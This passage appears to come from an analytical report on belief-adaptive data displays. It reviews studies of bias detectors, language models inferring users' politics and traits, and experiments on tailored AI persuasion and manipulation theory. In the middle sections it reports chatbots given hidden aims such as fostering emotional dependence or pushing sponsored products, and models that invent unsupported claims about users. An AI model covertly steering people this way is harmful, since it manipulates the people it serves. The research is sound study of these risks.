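A related defence starts from the fact that thinking takes time. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (Wesslen, Markant and colleagues, 2020) discusses anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial figure. If people adjust a first guess step by step, they should stop sooner when their time is valuable and a mistake would matter little. The paper cites an experiment on estimating when a bus would arrive, in which the strength of anchoring did vary with both factors. A visitor who gives the dashboard twenty seconds may likewise leave with a rough idea because a better one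 isn't worth another minute to her.

Some evidence from politics is reassuring too. *Bayesian or biased?* compared the political beliefs people held after receiving new information with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking were closer to the benchmark, and there was little sign that they used their ability to defend their own side. At least some departures from the benchmark may therefore come from not thinking hard enough rather than from wanting a particular answer.

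The biased visitor's half-counting and the departures of 0.1 that Xiong and colleagues measured are still errors. But if, as the objection holds, many departures from the benchmark reflect justified distrust or a reasonable use of time, fewer readers are biased than a designer might assume, and a system built to detect bias will more often report it in readers who have none.

### Detectors that always find something

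Ha and colleagues ran five detectors of exploration bias, meaning uneven attention to the data, on records of 12 people who each chose a committee of ten from 180 fictitious politicians. Two human coders had compared each person's choices with the full list and agreed that none of the 12 showed any bias. Every detector still produced false positives, often with high certainty, and the detectors tended to disagree about which attribute a person supposedly favoured.

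The models' assumptions are part of the trouble. One model keeps a probability of bias for each attribute and in effect assumes that the user is always biased. The system from *Competing Models* allows for an unbiased user, but only as one of the 512 possible combinations of each politician's nine attributes. The other 511 involve some bias. Ha and colleagues suggest that the two measures based on statistical comparisons could give a result of "no bias" if designers used them as proper hypothesis tests.

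The trial was hard because each session contained only 10 to 16 choices, and Ha and colleagues counted whichever attribute scored highest. Two coders can't be certain about so few choices either, and 12 sessions are too few to predict how often a detector would misfire on a city's website. The detectors did much better on a crime map, where some participants were told to look for one type of crime or one area. All five picked out the right attribute, though three missed the second attribute when the task involved both. The detectors seem better at spotting a preoccupation than at recognising when there is none.

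### What language models can guess about a stranger

A language model has much more background knowledge to draw on than a click counter does. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two models guessed whether people were Republicans or Democrats from what they had written on Debate.org and Reddit. The guesses were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of guesses that are correct with the share of a party's members that are identified. Random guessing scores about 0.5. From a single text, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. Combining its most confident guesses about each Reddit user raised the Reddit score to 0.80, even without any posts from political forums.

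GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better. But the Reddit users were easy cases, because the researchers had chosen people whose comments were popular in a strongly partisan forum. The model's least confident guesses were about as good as a coin toss and its most confident ones scored above 0.8, so a cautious designer could discard the weak guesses. Even so, party is only a rough guide to what someone thinks about injuries on 40 streets, since a Democrat's view may also depend on having watched traffic back up outside her house for a year.

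Models are less accurate on particular attitudes, especially those that don't follow party lines. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), models correctly predicted more than 60% of survey answers on subjects tied closely to party, such as how well the government was performing, but between 40% and 60% on subjects like political participation. On some questions, their answers also varied far less than real people's, making people seem more alike than they were. On a question about strong leaders, the spread was between a third and a half of the true spread.

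*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) compared demographic facts about a person with opinions the person had already stated, as clues to their other beliefs. Demographics helped most with religion, politics and science, while stated opinions were more useful for sport and entertainment. It isn't obvious which group a speed limit belongs to, because views on it may depend on party in one city and on where people park in another.

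Groups are also much easier to predict than individuals. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) used demographics to reconstruct how groups voted, but it cites benchmarks in which models matched only 30% to 40% of individual survey answers. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an election forecast, but not for a visitor whose page depends on the guess about her. More personal data may help less than one would hope. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that models imitating specific people from rich personal profiles were only slightly more accurate about individuals than models given just the person's demographics.

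Chen and colleagues built a pipeline that turns shopping records into personas. As a check, they predicted five personality traits of 46 shoppers, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and measured the average error.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Guess 3 for every trait | 1.022 |
| One interpretation of each shopper | 0.945 |
| Published population averages | 0.836 |
| Seven interpretations combined | 0.762 |
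| The average of these 46 shoppers | 0.662 |

Chen and colleagues blame the single interpretation's poor score on what they call persona bias, in which the model turns ambiguous behaviour into a stereotype, for instance by reading every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. Combining seven interpretations beat the published averages, but giving all 46 shoppers the group's own average scores would have been more accurate, as the last row shows. Researchers could compute those averages only because they already had the shoppers' actual scores, but the comparison suggests that most of the improvement came from estimating the group's averages more accurately. The correlation between predicted and actual traits was only 0.10, and its margin of error included zero.

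Models also make claims about people that go beyond what they were told. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models by giving them three facts about an invented person and setting tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. A separate model then checked each claim about the person against the three facts. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of the claims lacked adequate support. The rate was 27% for gifts, where a stated hobby is a real clue, and 58% for apartments. Yet when the researchers asked the models directly to list what they could infer and cite their evidence, the error rate was below 5%. The error rate evidently depends a great deal on how a system puts the question, and "design a page for this doubter" seems closer to describing an apartment than to listing evidence.

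None of these tests quite measures a person's belief about a factual question and how firmly she holds it, which is what the silent corrector needs. They also don't show what happens to people when a system acts on its guesses. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied the effects of personalised chatbots over time, but it instructed its model not to speculate about participants, and it names the effect of inferred traits as an important gap.

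### When a correction does more harm than good

An illustrative calculation gives a rough idea of how accurate an estimate of a visitor's bias must be before it is worth acting on. For visitors with the weak prior, Beta(2, 6), the correct posterior after 26 falls and 14 rises is Beta(28, 20), with a mean of 28/48, or 58.3%. A biased visitor who counts falls at half weight arrives at 15/35, or 42.9%. Suppose the silent corrector highlights the improved streets so that a visitor gives them exactly twice the weight. This restores the correct count for the biased visitor, but an unbiased visitor counts 52 falls instead of 26 and arrives at 54/74, or 73.0%.

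| Visitor | Page left alone | Falls highlighted | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 42.9% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Unbiased | 58.3% | 73.0% | 58.3% |

Highlighting thus removes an error of 15.5 points for a biased visitor and creates one of 14.6 points for an unbiased visitor. If p is the chance that the visitor is biased, highlighting reduces the expected error only when

p × 15.5 > (1 − p) × 14.6

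which means that p must exceed about 49%. The system has to be almost as sure as a coin toss that she is biased before it touches the page. That may sound like an easy standard to meet, but it isn't if most people are unbiased.

Suppose that one visitor in five is biased, and that a detector catches 80% of the biased visitors and wrongly flags 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 visitors, the detector flags 160 of the 200 who are biased and 240 of the 800 who are not. Only 40% of the flagged visitors are biased, which is below the break-even point. If the page leaves the flagged visitors alone, they will be wrong by 6.2 points on average. If it tries to correct them, they will be wrong by 8.8. Across all 1,000 visitors, correcting them raises the average error from 3.1 points to 4.1.

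The same detector would break even if about 26% of visitors were biased, or if it wrongly flagged about 21% of the unbiased ones instead of 30%. A modest improvement could therefore make it do more good than harm, but to know these rates the city would have to ask a sample of visitors for their beliefs before and after seeing the display. The calculation also favors the corrector by assuming that highlighting has exactly the intended strength. The real effect might be weaker, stronger or different for each reader.

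The mistakes also all push beliefs in the same direction. After the correction, the flagged visitors believe on average that injuries fell on 67% of streets like these, when the correct figure is 58%. To a city that likes its speed limit, the page would seem to be working well. A corrector that too readily classifies visitors as doubters would have much the same effect as mild advocacy for the limit, even if everyone at the city wanted accuracy. If it classified visitors as enthusiasts just as readily, its errors would go in both directions, but each misled visitor would be no better off.

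### Who gets the wrong page

A wrong estimate of bias harms people who were reading the data correctly, and some of them are more likely than others to get a misleading page.

Suppose two neighbourhoods are the same size, but 40% of visitors from the first are biased against the limit and only 10% from the second. With the same detector, 64% of flagged visitors from the first neighbourhood are biased, compared with 23% from the second. If the city cares only about average accuracy, it should act on flags in the first neighbourhood and ignore them in the second. An unbiased visitor from the first neighbourhood then has a 30% chance of getting a page that misleads her, because of how her neighbours think, while an unbiased visitor from the second has no such risk. Designers will be tempted to use group information anyway because it makes the system more accurate on average.

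Language models seem to rely on group stereotypes even without instructions to do so. On *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a test of whether chatbots can pick up preferences that users only hint at, models were right 48.9% of the time when the preference matched a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral, and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. The test covers preferences rather than beliefs about facts, but the same bias would make a display more likely to misjudge the motorist who supports the speed limit or the cyclist who doubts it.

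Sun and colleagues found that models made more unsupported claims about people who fitted a stereotype (44.8%) than about people who defied one (37.0%). This is compatible with the previous point because an unsupported claim can still be true, and that probably happens more often with typical people. Models make fewer unsupported guesses about atypical people, but those guesses are more likely to be wrong.

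People who read on someone else's behalf are also at risk. In *PersonaMem-v2*, models were right only 17.5% of the time when they had to distinguish other people's preferences from the user's own. On the dashboard, such readers could be journalists or carers whose clicks suggest doubts they don't share.

### Wrong estimates that confirm themselves

Because the layout affects what people click, a wrong guess about a reader's beliefs can produce clicks that appear to support it. The damage can then last longer than it would if later clicks corrected the guess.

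In another invented example, the engagement optimiser assigns a 40% chance that a visitor is a doubter. It assumes that doubters make 60% of their clicks on the 14 worsened streets and that everyone else makes 35%, the streets' share of the data. To hold her attention, it moves those streets to the top of the page, where anybody would click on them more. She makes ten clicks, six of them on the worsened streets. Under the optimiser's assumptions, that pattern is 3.6 times as likely from a doubter as from anyone else, so Bayes' rule raises the estimate from 40% to 71%. But if the new layout leads all visitors to click that way, her clicks are no evidence that she is a doubter, and the estimate should have stayed at 40%. The optimiser then uses the higher estimate as a reason to keep the 14 streets at the top.

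The silent corrector can fall into a similar trap from the other direction. It infers that a visitor neglects improvements and fills the top of her page with green streets. She wonders why the city is boasting and scrolls down to find the rest. The system records even more attention to the worsened streets and highlights the green ones more strongly, because it classifies her reasonable distrust of a slanted page as a more serious case of bias.

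With chatbots, the loop can run through the conversation. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* found that ChatGPT inferred political views from indirect remarks and gave answers that matched them, and it warns of an echo chamber. If a chatbot guesses that a reader doubts the speed limit and so talks mostly about the 14 streets, her next question will probably be about them too, and a system that keeps notes may record the interest as her own.

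A memory that rarely drops anything makes this worse. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation with two invented users. GPT-5.5 went from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. The researchers found no case of any model withdrawing an inference because the user had later contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in the profile after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The instructions told the models to retain earlier attributes, so the growth isn't surprising, but keeping attributes that have turned out to be false is a separate problem.

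Designers can weaken these loops by recording what was at the top of the page at each click and comparing the visitor with others who saw the same layout. They can also show the standard page on some visits, to get a reading that the adaptation hasn't influenced. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as stated by the user, inferred from evidence or generated without evidence, and treating unsupported inferences as hypotheses. They advise against choosing a model on the grounds that it reports making few unsupported guesses. Across their 12 models, those that reported the fewest tended to make the most, although this pattern is uncertain with so few models.

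### Smaller adjustments

A defender of the silent corrector could accept all this and reply that a sensible system would adjust the page only slightly when it was unsure of its estimates.

Chen and colleagues' method of combining interpretations is a working example. The final score for a trait is

ŝ = (Σ wₕsₕ + απ) / (Σ wₕ + α)

where each interpretation h contributes a score sₕ with weight wₕ, π is the population average, and α sets how strongly the result leans towards that average. The weaker the evidence, the larger α becomes. If the seven interpretations put a shopper's extraversion at 4.6, the population average is 3.2 and the two sides carry equal weight, the system settles on 3.9. This protects against confident stereotyping, and it is part of the reason why the combined estimate did better than the single one.

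The page can also hedge by making a smaller correction. Suppose 40% of the 400 flagged visitors are biased, and the corrector increases the weight of falls by a third instead of doubling it. The biased visitors then reach 49.2% and the unbiased ones 64.7%.

| Treatment of flagged visitors | Error if biased | Error if unbiased | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the page alone | 15.5 points | 0 | 6.2 points | 96 |
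| Increase weight of falls by a third | 9.2 points | 6.4 points | 7.5 points | 58 |
| Double the weight of falls | 0 | 14.6 points | 8.8 points | 129 |

By average error, hedging is better than the full correction, but doing nothing is better still. By average squared error, which counts one large mistake as worse than several small ones, hedging is clearly the best of the three. The defender therefore has a good reply if the aim is to prevent gross misconceptions, but a poor one if the aim is to minimize readers' average error. Either way, hedging makes 240 people who were right slightly wrong in order to make 160 others less wrong, and statistics can't determine whether that is fair.

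The system could also ask the visitor directly. A slider like the one Kim and colleagues built would immediately separate the firm visitor from the other two, and asking whether she trusts the city's choice of streets would help identify the wary one. The corrector would no longer work silently, but it would use what she has said instead of a guess about her.

A display can sometimes help biased readers without estimating their bias. If the page printed "26 fell, 14 rose" in large type, with a note on how the city picked the streets, a visitor who undercounts falls might correct herself, and an unbiased visitor would lose nothing.

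## How much tailored emphasis changes what people believe

The calculations for the silent corrector assumed that highlighting makes a visitor give the improved streets exactly twice the weight. Only experiments can show how strongly emphasis affects beliefs. Much of the recent evidence comes from conversations with chatbots, where researchers can keep the facts fixed and vary what the chatbot emphasizes.

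### The same evidence, told to suit the listener

In the investment experiment from *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 American investors ranked three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but appeared only as A, B and C. Each had a card with market data on the front and arguments for and against investing on the back. Participants then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for one of the six possible orders, and ranked the companies again. The researchers rotated through the six orders, so the AI's position didn't depend on what the participant thought.

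For half of the participants, the AI also had a profile of their circumstances and values, and it had to connect every reply to something in their lives. A participant's occupation and strongest value determined which criterion the argument opened with, while age and location set the time horizon. The AI might tell someone that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". It followed the same six steps with or without the profile, and could use only the figures and arguments on the cards. A separate language model, which wasn't told who was in which group, assessed the transcripts and found that both groups had heard about the same amount of the evidence.

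The share of participants who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% without the profile to 59.2% with it. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the AI's ranking. They calculated the distance from that ranking by adding up how many places each company was from where the AI put it, which gives 0 for identical rankings and 4 for the most different ones. The average movement was 0.98 without the profile and 1.48 with it. Matching the AI's tone to the participant's personality had a smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

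The ranking had no correct answer. All three companies were defensible first choices, and participants' initial rankings included all six orders. The tailored version therefore can't have succeeded by explaining the right answer more clearly. It also didn't find the companies that suited each person, because the AI would have used the same age and occupation to argue for the opposite order if the rotation had assigned it. But without a correct ranking, the experiment measures influence but can't show that anyone ended up with a false belief.

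The speed-limit dashboard raises both kinds of question. One is how often injuries fall on streets after such a limit is introduced. This question has a normative posterior, the belief a visitor should hold given the evidence, so her answer can be wrong. The other is whether the limit is worth keeping, which also depends on how she weighs injuries against journey times. Several answers to that question are reasonable, so emphasis can more easily change her decision.

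A second measure makes the result harder to interpret. Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each company. The gap between the AI's first and last choices moved in the AI's favour by about 27 points whether or not it had used the profile. The margin of error on the difference between those two conditions is roughly ten points either way, so tailoring may still have had a modest effect on the ratings. It may also have done little to change how people assessed the companies and mainly changed close decisions.

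Second, the AI had every participant's initial ranking and reasons, even when it had no profile. In its opening message, it stressed the strengths of companies it ranked higher than the participant did, and the main risk of the participant's favourite. Everyone therefore received emphasis adapted to their beliefs, and the jump from 35.0% to 59.2% is the effect of adding personal details. The experiment had no group whose AI lacked information about their beliefs, so it can't show how much adapting to beliefs achieves by itself.

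The study also has more ordinary limits. Participants invested no money and gave their second ranking right after the conversation, and the profile combined so many details that the researchers can't tell which ones mattered. The AI also constantly referred to participants' own lives, which may have made them pay more attention regardless of which facts it stressed.

### Hidden aims in everyday advice

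Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested tailoring that did include the participant's belief. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday subjects such as money, health and relationships. They gave the chatbot a hidden aim in four of the six groups. Some aims were harmful, such as making users emotionally dependent on the chatbot or steering them towards sponsored products. Others were prosocial, such as encouraging users to seek support from people they knew. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

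The tailored chatbots received the participant's initial rating, demographics, personality scores and values. The untailored ones received none of this and had instructions to keep their replies generic. The table shows how many points, on average, participants' beliefs moved towards the chatbot's hidden aim.

| Hidden aim | Untailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.70 | 10.38 |
| Prosocial | −2.77 | −0.36 |

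Tailoring had no statistically detectable effect. For harmful aims it added 0.7 points, but with about 170 people in each group, the margin of error is around 4.6 points either way. The study is good evidence against a very large effect of tailoring but only weak evidence against a small one.

The difference between harmful and prosocial aims is much clearer, and Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends. But they also explain that participants may already have agreed with many of the prosocial statements, which left them little room to move. In the investment experiment, people who started furthest from the AI's ranking also moved furthest towards it. Harmful aims may therefore have produced larger shifts because of where people started, rather than because bad advice is inherently more persuasive.

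A shift of ten points also doesn't show how much emphasis alone can change beliefs, because the chatbots could choose from tactics such as guilt, flattery, false urgency and appeals to experts. Most of these have no equivalent on a page that only rearranges true figures.

### Why spotting manipulative language isn't enough

Shen and colleagues also tried existing methods for detecting manipulation on their conversations, but none of the results correlated well with how much people's beliefs had changed. Many of these methods come from research on film dialogue, court transcripts or simulated conversations, in which researchers labeled the tactic in a piece of text but didn't measure whether the text changed a reader's mind.

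Labeling the tactic in a message also doesn't account for differences between readers. The same appeal to guilt might move one person by 30 points and annoy another, and someone who already agrees with the chatbot can hardly move at all. The labels themselves are uncertain, since two trained people who labeled 98 of the chatbot's messages agreed on the tactic in 55% of them.

Predicting the change in belief directly worked better. The researchers gave four language models each conversation and the participant's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. GPT-4o's predicted changes correlated at 0.46 with the real ones, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people. Adding the participant's demographics and personality made little consistent difference.

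These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to audit a belief-adaptive display by scanning its wording. The dashboard has little text, and if its captions are neutral and its figures are true, a detector of manipulative language would pass both the advocate and the open assistant, whatever effect each has on visitors.

### When a generic message does almost as well

The largest experiments have found that tailoring adds very little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults had conversations in which one of 19 language models tried to change their minds on a political issue. They rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after.

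The researchers tried three ways of tailoring. They put the participant's initial attitude and her reasons for it into the model's instructions. They trained models on conversations that came with this information plus demographic and political details. They also used a second model, given the same details, to choose the reply that seemed most likely to persuade her. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any of the studies.

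Other choices mattered much more than tailoring. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.34 points compared with a control group, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, so the effect of tailoring was roughly the size associated with one or two more claims. Telling a model to reframe an issue in moral terms worked less well than the plain instruction to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a dashboard that shows only true figures may not gain their full advantage.

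Earlier work on written messages had similar results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 tailored political messages to recipients' personal attributes. On average, the tailored messages did no better than a well-written generic message. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that when a model wrote arguments while playing someone with a particular political affiliation, the arguments were no more effective with readers who shared that affiliation.

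A possible reason is that most people find the same message most persuasive. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites work showing that targeted messages are rarely more effective than the single best message for the whole population. If the map of 26 green streets is the most persuasive view for nearly every doubter, the advocate gains little by working out what kind of doubter each visitor is, and the city could do almost as well with its poster.

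Tailoring can also backfire when the system misjudges the reader. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested charity appeals in two studies. Tailored messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of them, while messages tailored to the wrong kind of recipient did worse than generic ones in both. If a system often misjudges its readers, the losses from its mistakes could cancel the gains from its correct guesses, which may partly explain why average effects are so small.

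### Can these findings be reconciled?

The experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they tailored to different things and measured different outcomes.

| Experiment | What only the tailored version used | What tailoring added |
|---|---|---|
| *Annie, Are You Okay?* | Circumstances and values | 24 more people in 100 changed their ranking, with no clear effect on the 0–100 ratings |
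| Shen and colleagues | Initial belief, demographics, personality and values | 0.7 points towards a harmful aim, give or take 4.6 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial attitude, with reasons or demographics | 0.43 points, give or take 0.21 |

None of the three found a large effect on the 0–100 scales. The large effect appeared when people ranked three similar companies, and a slight change of mind can reverse the order of two that someone rates almost equally. A person's circumstances may also be more relevant to an investment than to a national policy. And GPT-5.4 is newer than any model in the political experiments, so it may be better at using personal details.

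Experiments with a few hundred participants are too small to show whether tailoring has a small effect or none. In the study by Shen and colleagues, belief changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 300 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect, and about 41,000 in each for an effect of 0.43 points.

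Which answer is right matters to the people running the page. An average gain of half a point would be useful to an advocate with millions of readers and a close referendum ahead. A silent corrector couldn't do much with it, because it is meant to move a particular visitor from 43% to 58%, and tailoring that adds half a point would barely change her belief.

### Conspiracy theories and the role of new facts

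The most impressive results for tailored conversation concern conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers talk to GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person with evidence chosen for their theory. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, even among people with entrenched beliefs, and the effect remained two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also declined.

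Follow-up studies suggest that the result is robust. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the conversations with 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted in most of them. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that such conversations also reduce belief in conspiracy theories closely tied to prejudice (*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*).

The 20% reduction is the combined effect of tailoring and a great deal of evidence, so it doesn't contradict the finding that tailoring adds little. Someone who believes a theory for an unusual reason needs an answer to that reason, and a chatbot can supply facts she has never seen. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that most of the persuasive effect came from information. The conspiracy dialogues are therefore better evidence for the effect of tailoring which facts people receive than for the effect of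 tailoring the emphasis on facts they already have.

On the dashboard, a doubter might think that drivers had simply moved to neighbouring streets and caused crashes there. Moving the green map to the top of her page wouldn't address that concern, but data on the neighbouring streets might. The open assistant could ask what worried her and then show her those data. A persuader could use the same technique to mislead, and Shen and colleagues cite later work by Costello and others showing that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

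### From a conversation to a page

A web page lacks some of the advantages of a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their chatbots with 200-word messages written by the same models. Conversation was 41% more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5, or about ten points compared with seven. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and the model could respond to objections. It has no chance to do that when a visitor spends twenty seconds on the dashboard.

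A page might benefit more than a chatbot from an estimate of the reader's beliefs. Even an untailored chatbot soon learns what someone thinks because she tells it, so giving it her belief rating in advance adds little. A page without an estimate can infer her beliefs only from her clicks. The small effects of tailoring in conversation may therefore understate how much a belief estimate would help a display, although the disappointing results for tailored political messages suggest that knowing someone's demographics wouldn't help much.

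Emphasis in a chart may also matter. The eye-tracking experiments by He and colleagues suggest that directing a reader's gaze can steer her judgement, and the visible aids that Kim and colleagues tested helped somewhat. But none of these experiments changed the order of a news feed or search results, or the size or colour of items in a chart, according to what the reader believed.

The experiments support the fairly narrow claim that a chatbot can tip a close decision by connecting its argument to someone's life, even when the evidence stays the same. The effect of a layout change on a visitor's estimate of the share of streets that improved is still uncertain, and could be half a percentage point or ten.

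The city could measure the effect of tailored emphasis by asking visitors for a best guess and a range before and after they see a page. It would randomly assign each visitor a standard page, a page with emphasis tailored to their first answer, or a page tailored to another visitor's first answer. If both tailored pages moved people equally, the cause would be the more striking layout and not the match with their beliefs. Comparing the final answers with each visitor's normative posterior would also show whether the tailored page had made people more accurate or merely more favourable to the limit.

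### Why asking users what they think of a system doesn't work

Visitors' ratings of how fair, helpful and trustworthy they found the page can stay the same, rise or fall without showing how much the system has influenced anyone, though they would be easier to collect.

In the investment experiment, participants rated the AI on seven qualities, including trustworthiness, intelligence and whether its ranking was right. Tailoring to their circumstances had no detectable effect on any of these ratings, even though far more people changed their own rankings with the tailored version. A company that relied on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the two versions were interchangeable. People who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards its ranking, but were also less likely to say it was right.

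Ratings can even be the opposite of actual effects. *Annie, Are You Okay?* describes a study by Eder and colleagues in which people rated models that shared their opinions as the most persuasive, although those models changed their opinions least. It also describes work by Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces designed to stop people from relying too heavily on an AI. The designs that did this best received the worst ratings, so a developer who chose by ratings would have rejected them.

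In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the headset secretly passed their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot, which had instructions to adapt its tone. Participants rated these conversations 1.42 points more persuasive than the others on a seven-point scale. After the researchers told them about the sensing, the difference shrank to 0.33 points, but the sensing's effect on their opinions did not detectably change. Because the announcement always came halfway through the session, tiredness or familiarity could explain the lower ratings, and 24 people are too few to rule out a real drop in influence.

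Whether tailoring works is disputed, and some of the evidence in its favour shows only that people view tailored messages as more persuasive, not that the messages persuade them. Studies that measure beliefs before and after a message deserve more weight.

Participants in the investment study did report being more influenced by the AI when it tailored its emphasis, with their average rating rising from 4.46 to 5.20 out of 7. A survey about the dashboard should therefore ask about influence as well as trust. But the answers wouldn't identify the visitors who had changed their minds most. The investors who started furthest from the AI's ranking changed their minds most, yet they did not report feeling clearly more influenced.

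## Which accounts of manipulation apply

People can change others' beliefs without manipulating them. Teachers do it routinely, and the open assistant would be pointless if it never changed visitors' beliefs. So the city couldn't tell which versions of the dashboard had manipulated visitors, even if it measured exactly how much each version changed their beliefs.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with both coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates that question from the question of when manipulation is wrong. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. For example, an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where the bomb is has manipulated her, and most people would approve. A good aim might therefore justify a manipulative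 version of the dashboard, though calling a version manipulative is still a serious charge.

### Influence the visitor can't see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it, or if it keeps her from becoming aware of it by defeating assumptions she can normally rely on. They define it this way because a person who knows somebody is trying to sway her can allow for that when she decides. If she doesn't know, she thinks the decision is her own when it is partly someone else's, which is why people who find out afterwards say they feel like puppets.

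The part about reliable assumptions answers an objection from Cass Sunstein, who co-invented the nudge. Sunstein thinks hiddenness is too hard to define, since a government that prints frightening pictures on cigarette packets doesn't explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that the government doesn't need to explain it, because smokers correctly assume that health officials want them to smoke less. If the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials to print the pictures so that smokers would take up drinking, the same pictures would be a hidden influence.

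Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a cognitive bias, and often target each person's weaknesses individually. But Susser and colleagues argue that only hiddenness is strictly necessary for manipulation, and that targeting makes it more worrying. In their example, someone loves martinis but worries about gaining weight, and agrees that she shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she decides not to drink. Her friends have manipulated her, even though the articles are relevant and her decision is better by her own standards.

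The silent corrector behaves much like these friends. It shows a visitor true and relevant facts to make her beliefs more accurate, but it hides its plan. She assumes that everyone sees the same streets at the top of the page, which is normally a safe assumption about a city's website. The advocate also makes this assumption false, but with a more partisan aim. Only the open assistant tells her what it is doing.

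Susser and colleagues call nudges manipulative when they are hidden *and* exploit vulnerabilities. A defender of the silent corrector could argue that it doesn't meet this definition because it repairs a vulnerability. But the nudges that Susser and colleagues don't consider manipulative, because they correct people's weaknesses, are also transparent, and the martini case shows that a beneficial result doesn't excuse concealment.

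The engagement optimiser is harder to classify, because this account also requires that someone intends the influence to be hidden. One of its examples is Uber's practice of lining up a driver's next ride before the current one ends. This puts pressure on drivers, but they understand what is happening, so it isn't clearly manipulative. Secretly timing the company's reminders to arrive when a driver's bills were due would be more clearly manipulative. Most visitors to the dashboard probably know that websites try to keep them reading, but fewer would guess that the order of the streets depends on a prediction about them. The city manipulates them if it deliberately keeps quiet about this, but not if nobody there ever considered whether visitors would notice.

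Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation must have an effect, whereas a lie that deceives nobody is still a lie. Since tailoring moved political opinions by less than half a point in the largest experiments, the advocate's tailoring might leave most visitors unmanipulated. But they also call a strategy a *manipulative practice* if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation, and an advocate with a million visitors should expect to move at least some of them.

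### Open manipulation

The standard counterexample to the hidden-influence account is the guilt trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. He has hidden nothing, and she may know what he is doing, but most people would say he manipulated her. Nagging and peer pressure are often just as open.

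Susser and colleagues deny that these are cases of manipulation. In their view, if Janice couldn't resist the pressure, her father coerced her, and if she could, she gave in to a bad reason. This is consistent, but it implies that people misuse the word whenever they call a blatant guilt trip manipulative. Others have tried to save the idea that manipulation is hidden by requiring only that the manipulator's *intention* be hidden. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, that doesn't help with a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager's intention is obvious.

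Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a scheming car salesman has not manipulated a customer who sees through him, so whether he manipulates depends on how alert his customers are. Governments might then conclude that they should educate the public instead of restraining the salesmen. The idea of a manipulative practice answers much of this objection, because the salesman's method stays manipulative even when one customer sees through it.

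Klenk has another case that is closer to the dashboard and harder to answer. Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion, and that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still ends up resenting the media and the Left more than before. A visitor to the dashboard could likewise know that the page puts worsened streets on top to hold her attention, and still leave with a gloomier view of the limit than the figures support. If Marianne is a victim of manipulation, knowing about an influence doesn't always neutralise it.

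These arguments rest mostly on intuitions about imagined people. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, caution that such intuitions may be peculiar to philosophers from Western, educated and rich societies. Counterexamples are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, especially when reasonable people disagree about the case. Guilt trips are among the stronger counterexamples because people outside philosophy commonly call them manipulative too.

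### Going around a person's reason

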